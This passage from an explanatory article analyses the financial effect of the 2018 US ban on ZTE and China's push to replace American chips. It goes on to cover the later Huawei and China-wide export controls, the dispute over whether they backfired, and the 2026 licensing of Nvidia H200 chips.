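| RMB billion | First half 2017 | First half 2018 | Full year 2017 | Full year 2018 |
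|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 54.0 | 39.4 | 108.8 | 85.5 |
| Net profit or loss | 2.3 | −7.8 | 4.6 | −7.0 |
| Net profit or loss without one-off items | 2.0 | −2.4 | 0.9 | −3.4 |

The penalty therefore accounts for most of the loss reported in August. Without it and the other one-off items, ZTE would still have lost RMB 2.4 billion in the half-year, compared with a profit of RMB 2.0 billion a year earlier. ZTE attributed its poor operating results to the shutdown, but the underlying loss for the full year also reflects larger provisions for customers who might not pay.

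The damage to ZTE's business appears in its results for April to June, when it lost RMB 2.4 billion excluding one-off items. ZTE also reported a loss of RMB 5.4 billion for January to March, before the ban began, apparently because it charged the penalty to that quarter. It had said in June that it would revise its first-quarter report to reflect the order and the settlement. Excluding one-off items, the first-quarter loss was only RMB 28 million.

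ZTE's revenue fell by RMB 23.3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in 2018. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the ban had already cost ZTE at least $3.1 billion, so they may have been counting lost sales rather than lost profit.

ZTE's network business recovered quickly. Compared with a year earlier, revenue from telephone operators fell 27% in the first half of 2018 but rose about 7% in the second, perhaps because operators had postponed orders instead of cancelling them. Consumer revenue, mostly from phones, fell 36% in the first half and about 55% in the second, after the ban had ended. Phone buyers and retailers could switch brands more easily than an operator could replace a network, and many apparently did not come back that year.

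## Dependence on US chips after the ZTE case, 2018 to 2026

The ban on ZTE lasted only three months, but it drew attention in China to how much else the country imported. On 28 May 2018, during the ban, President Xi Jinping told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. By then a state newspaper had spent more than five weeks describing technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off.

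### The 35 chokepoint technologies

*Science and Technology Daily*, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology oversees, published 35 articles in 2018 on "chokepoint" technologies. These are imports whose loss would disrupt an industry because no adequate substitute is available. The first article, about the machines that print circuits onto chips, appeared on 19 April, three days after the Commerce Department announced the ZTE order. The second followed the next day, under a headline that CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) translates as "ZTE's Chip Problem, China's Worry".

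According to *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, an English summary of the series, the newspaper called ZTE "completely reliant" on American and British chips for optical links above 25 gigabits per second. Such a link needs lasers to send light down the fibre, photodetectors to receive it, and electronic chips to drive the lasers and amplify the signal. Chinese companies already made slower versions of all these parts. For chips in general, the newspaper said China was two generations behind, mass-producing 28-nanometre circuits while companies abroad mass-produced 10-nanometre ones.

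The series partly blamed Chinese buyers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from the articles that many Chinese companies doubted the quality of domestic parts and put their own brands and profits ahead of industrial policy. For example, Chinese capacitors were good enough for the country's armed forces, but phone makers wanted large batches of nearly identical ones and bought them from big foreign manufacturers. Domestic parts were not always cheaper either. A Chinese force sensor for robots cost over $4,000, while an American company sold one for $3,000 to $4,000. The computer scientist Li Guojie pointed out that Chinese chips could hardly improve if nobody used them, and that the government had wavered over buying them itself.

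Before 2018, a company like ZTE had good commercial reasons to buy American chips. A ban gives it a reason not to, which is stronger the longer the company expects the ban to last. Xia Gang, an engineer who discussed chip design software in the series, expected Chinese users to respond to a short embargo by pirating foreign programs and waiting for it to end. He thought only an embargo lasting decades would force China to rely on its own software. By that reasoning, the 89-day ban on ZTE probably changed buying habits less than the prospect of another ban did.

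### Earlier policy and what the order added

The Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry for years. In 2014 it adopted a policy to build a world-leading one across the whole supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That same year it set up a national fund to invest in chip companies. In Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, it set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. In its 2016 national innovation strategy, it complained that others controlled China's "key and core technologies", a phrase Xi also often uses.

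The order therefore probably made an existing Chinese goal more urgent rather than creating a new one. According to the newsletter theasymmetric, after the United States showed it could cripple two leading Chinese technology companies, China set up a national technology security system and its main science funding body began an emergency project on chokepoints. Some Chinese experts thought the response was poorly co-ordinated. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes a paper that called for an early-warning system and a more senior decision-making body, and sees this proposal as a forerunner of the Central Commission for Science and Technology, which China created in early 2023.

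The effect of the ZTE order is hard to separate from the effects of later events. By September 2020, when Xi told scientists that China still relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials, the United States had already restricted Huawei, a much larger company.

### From one company to a class of products

BIS added Huawei, ZTE's main Chinese rival, to the Entity List in May 2019. It accused Huawei of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, specifically by evading sanctions on Iran. Legally, this resembled ZTE's 2016 listing more than the 2018 denial order. Suppliers needed a licence to provide Huawei with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, but a series of temporary licences softened the effect.

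BIS could act before a conviction. Seven and a half years later, a federal jury in New York found Huawei guilty of violating the Iran sanctions and other crimes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering. Huawei welcomed the acquittal and said the other charges also lacked a factual and legal basis, in a statement covered in Caixin's *美司法部起诉华为案获裁决 华为称将全面审慎评估* (2026).

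After the 2019 listing, Huawei still had an important source of supply in the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them, and a chip made in Taiwan with little US content could fall outside the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended its rules so that a foreign-made chip for Huawei could need a licence if the factory used certain US equipment, even if the chip contained no American parts. BIS tightened the rule that August.

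张 (2026), in *德国博世因向华为供货被美国罚了4700万美元*, describes how US authorities penalised the German company Bosch under this rule. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei over $70 million of sensors and software without US licences. Chip production for nine of the sensor models used a non-American supplier's machine that was itself a direct product of controlled US technology. In August 2020, Bosch's compliance staff had told colleagues that products with less than 25% American parts were unrestricted. This is the *de minimis* test, which does not exempt products covered by the 2020 rule. In June 2026, US authorities announced penalties of about $47.6 million, including surrendered profits, although part of one sum may count towards the other.

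In October 2022 BIS went further and restricted advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, for China as a whole.

| | ZTE, 2018 | Huawei, 2019–2020 | China, from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted buyers | Two named companies | Huawei and listed affiliates | Buyers in China generally |
| Stated reason | False statements during probation | National security and foreign policy, including dealings with Iran | Military and AI uses of advanced chips |
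| Products | Everything subject to the EAR | Everything subject to the EAR, which from 2020 included more foreign-made chips | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Way out | A new settlement | A licence, or removal from the list | A licence, a less powerful product or a change in the rules |

ZTE got its supplies back by paying a penalty and replacing its leadership. A Chinese company cannot escape the 2022 controls that way, because they apply whatever the company has done. But the controls do not cover ordinary parts, so the ceramic capacitor that nobody could sell to ZTE in May 2018 would not need a licence under them. Sellers can also design products that fall outside the controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made versions of its chips for China that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS restricted those versions in 2023.

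The ZTE order was a precedent mainly because it showed what a cutoff could do. According to theasymmetric, China learned that "a flick of a pen" on the other side of the world could cripple its best companies, at least for a time. American officials could draw the same conclusion. But the later controls had a different rationale. BIS had punished ZTE for lying, while the Congressional Research Service dates the tightening of US chip policy to 2018 and attributes it to concern about China's plans for a self-sufficient chip industry and its military use of commercial technology.

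Lifting the ban may also have set a precedent for bargaining over export controls. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. Some former US officials have objected to trading security decisions for commercial concessions, noting that the United States used to refuse to do so. Trump's intervention for ZTE during the 2018 trade talks looks like an early exception, although the settlement itself contained no Chinese concession.

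### What Huawei had that ZTE lacked

Huawei kept operating even though it depended on American suppliers at least as much as ZTE did. According to *Backfire*, an October 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, American companies accounted for a third of Huawei's expenses in 2019 and made up 33 of its 92 top suppliers. ZTE bought about a quarter of its components from American companies.

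Huawei had more time to adjust than ZTE, which had no grace period. Temporary licences and a gap in the rules for foreign-made chips gave Huawei about 15 months before the restrictions took full effect in August 2020.

Huawei also had larger stocks. Its inventory of raw materials, including electronic components, grew by more than 86% from 2017 to 2018. ITIF attributes this growth to the actions Congress and the administration took against Huawei from late 2017. The ban on ZTE was probably another reason. Unlike ZTE under the denial order, Huawei could legally use its stocks, because the Entity List restricts deliveries.

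Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had developed at least 120 designs by 2012. That year a US congressional committee published a critical report on Huawei, and the company began preparing for possible restrictions. The day after BIS announced Huawei's listing, HiSilicon's chief executive told staff that their work had been a "spare tire" for Huawei's survival. The Chinese government also supported Huawei with more than $30 billion towards buying two chip plants and building at least three others.

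These advantages did not protect Huawei's phone business. Its share of the world smartphone market fell from 20% in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4% by December 2024. HiSilicon's share of smartphone processors fell from 16% to zero between 2020 and 2022, because it could design chips but had lost TSMC as its manufacturer. In 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of private and state-backed investors for about $15 billion, which allowed Honor to buy foreign chips again.

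Huawei's network business, like ZTE's, held up much better, with a world market share of 29% in early 2018 and 31% in 2024. The Chinese state helped Huawei keep that share. State-owned China Mobile gave Huawei 60% of its contracts for 5G stations in 2021, so the steady market share is weaker evidence of the quality of Huawei's substitutes than it might seem.

### The dispute over whether the controls backfired

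ITIF argues that the restrictions made Huawei more innovative and mostly hurt American companies. Huawei says it replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards in 2023. Three months after the listing, it released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which runs on about a billion devices and competes with Google's Android. Huawei spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research and development between 2019 and 2023. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

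That estimate rests on two figures. Before the restrictions, about $33 of every $100 in Huawei's operating costs went to American companies. ITIF assumes that $15 still did afterwards, a loss of $18. It calls this cautious, since anecdotal evidence suggests the remaining purchases were only $5 to $10. But ITIF is less cautious in assuming that the figure would have stayed at $33 without the controls. If Huawei had gradually cut its American purchases to $25 anyway, the controls would have cost its American suppliers only $10 of every $100. Some decline seems likely, given that China had been trying to replace foreign chips since 2014.

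ITIF's own history of Huawei raises a similar problem. Huawei more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, and parts of HarmonyOS go back to work from 2014 or earlier. Research spending grew more slowly after the restrictions than before, although it reached record levels in 2023 and 2024. Fear of a cutoff evidently drove much of this investment, so US policy did encourage substitution, but much of that work came before the 2019 listing. ITIF is more convincing about products that Huawei could no longer buy at all, such as Google's phone software, which it had little choice but to replace with its own.

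There is also plenty of evidence that China still needs foreign technology. ITIF treats Huawei's Ascend AI chips as a rival to Nvidia's, but according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed them in violation of US export controls. If so, the leading Chinese substitute relied on technology that the controls cover. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type of memory that some experts consider a key chokepoint for the Ascend series. In 2025 China reportedly pressed the United States to relax its restrictions on that memory. Chinese chipmakers that are not on the Entity List, including the memory maker CXMT, continued to buy American manufacturing equipment.

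Caixin Global (2026) reported that China's strategic imports from the United States had mostly declined, but that China was still more than 30% dependent on them in 158 product categories.

Hu Weiwu, who worked on China's Loongson processors, told *Science and Technology Daily* in 2018 that China could have coped if the ban on ZTE had come in 2023. In December 2025, more than seven years after the ban, ZTE still used Qualcomm processors in its high-end phones and bought from Intel, AMD and other American companies for its phones, servers and network equipment, according to *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025). These purchases don't prove that a second ban would stop ZTE as quickly as the first, since the company may have stocks or alternative designs that it had not prepared in 2018.

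### ZTE and AI chips in 2026

ZTE's need for advanced chips has probably grown, because it now sells much more computing equipment. This business made up 24.6% of its revenue in 2025 and 35.1% in the first half of 2026, according to DoNews' *中兴*, a page of Chinese technology news. Total revenue rose from RMB 85.5 billion in 2018, the year of the ban, to RMB 133.9 billion in 2025.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, to China in return for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, under a policy set out in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

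ZTE Kangxun, the subsidiary that BIS named in the 2018 order, was among the companies later allowed to buy the H200, according to Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (July 2026).

Chinese companies needed approval from their own government as well as from the United States. In January 2026 China conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, but one source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive for the companies to place orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent*. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered no chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten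 Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. In 2018, Chinese officials had asked the United States to reconsider its ban on ZTE.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining tool and complained that the department had not added a Chinese company to one of its main restricted lists since October.

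China then let some chips in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. However, most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China. James thought the chips had come too late for Nvidia, because Chinese products had taken over the market. It is unclear whether ZTE has received any of the chips.

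ZTE's access to American chips also depends on the bribery investigation. The company confirmed in December 2025 that it was in talks with the Justice Department, according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025). One source told Freifeld and Lynch that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had violated its 2018 settlement, a violation that could bring back the ban. A $1 billion payment would be close to ZTE's 2024 profit, and any new settlement would need the Chinese government's approval.

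Bribery may not breach the settlement at all, and the most recent act under investigation took place in 2018, possibly before the June settlement. If ZTE gave BIS false information about the contracts, that would be a much clearer breach, similar to the one that led to the first ban. The H200 licence suggests that the department was not about to cut ZTE off in July 2026, but it would not protect ZTE if BIS found a breach, because a denial order like the one of 2018 would prohibit ZTE from using the licence.

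Chinese companies may also find it harder to use chips kept abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can affect even Chinese companies that only rent computing power.
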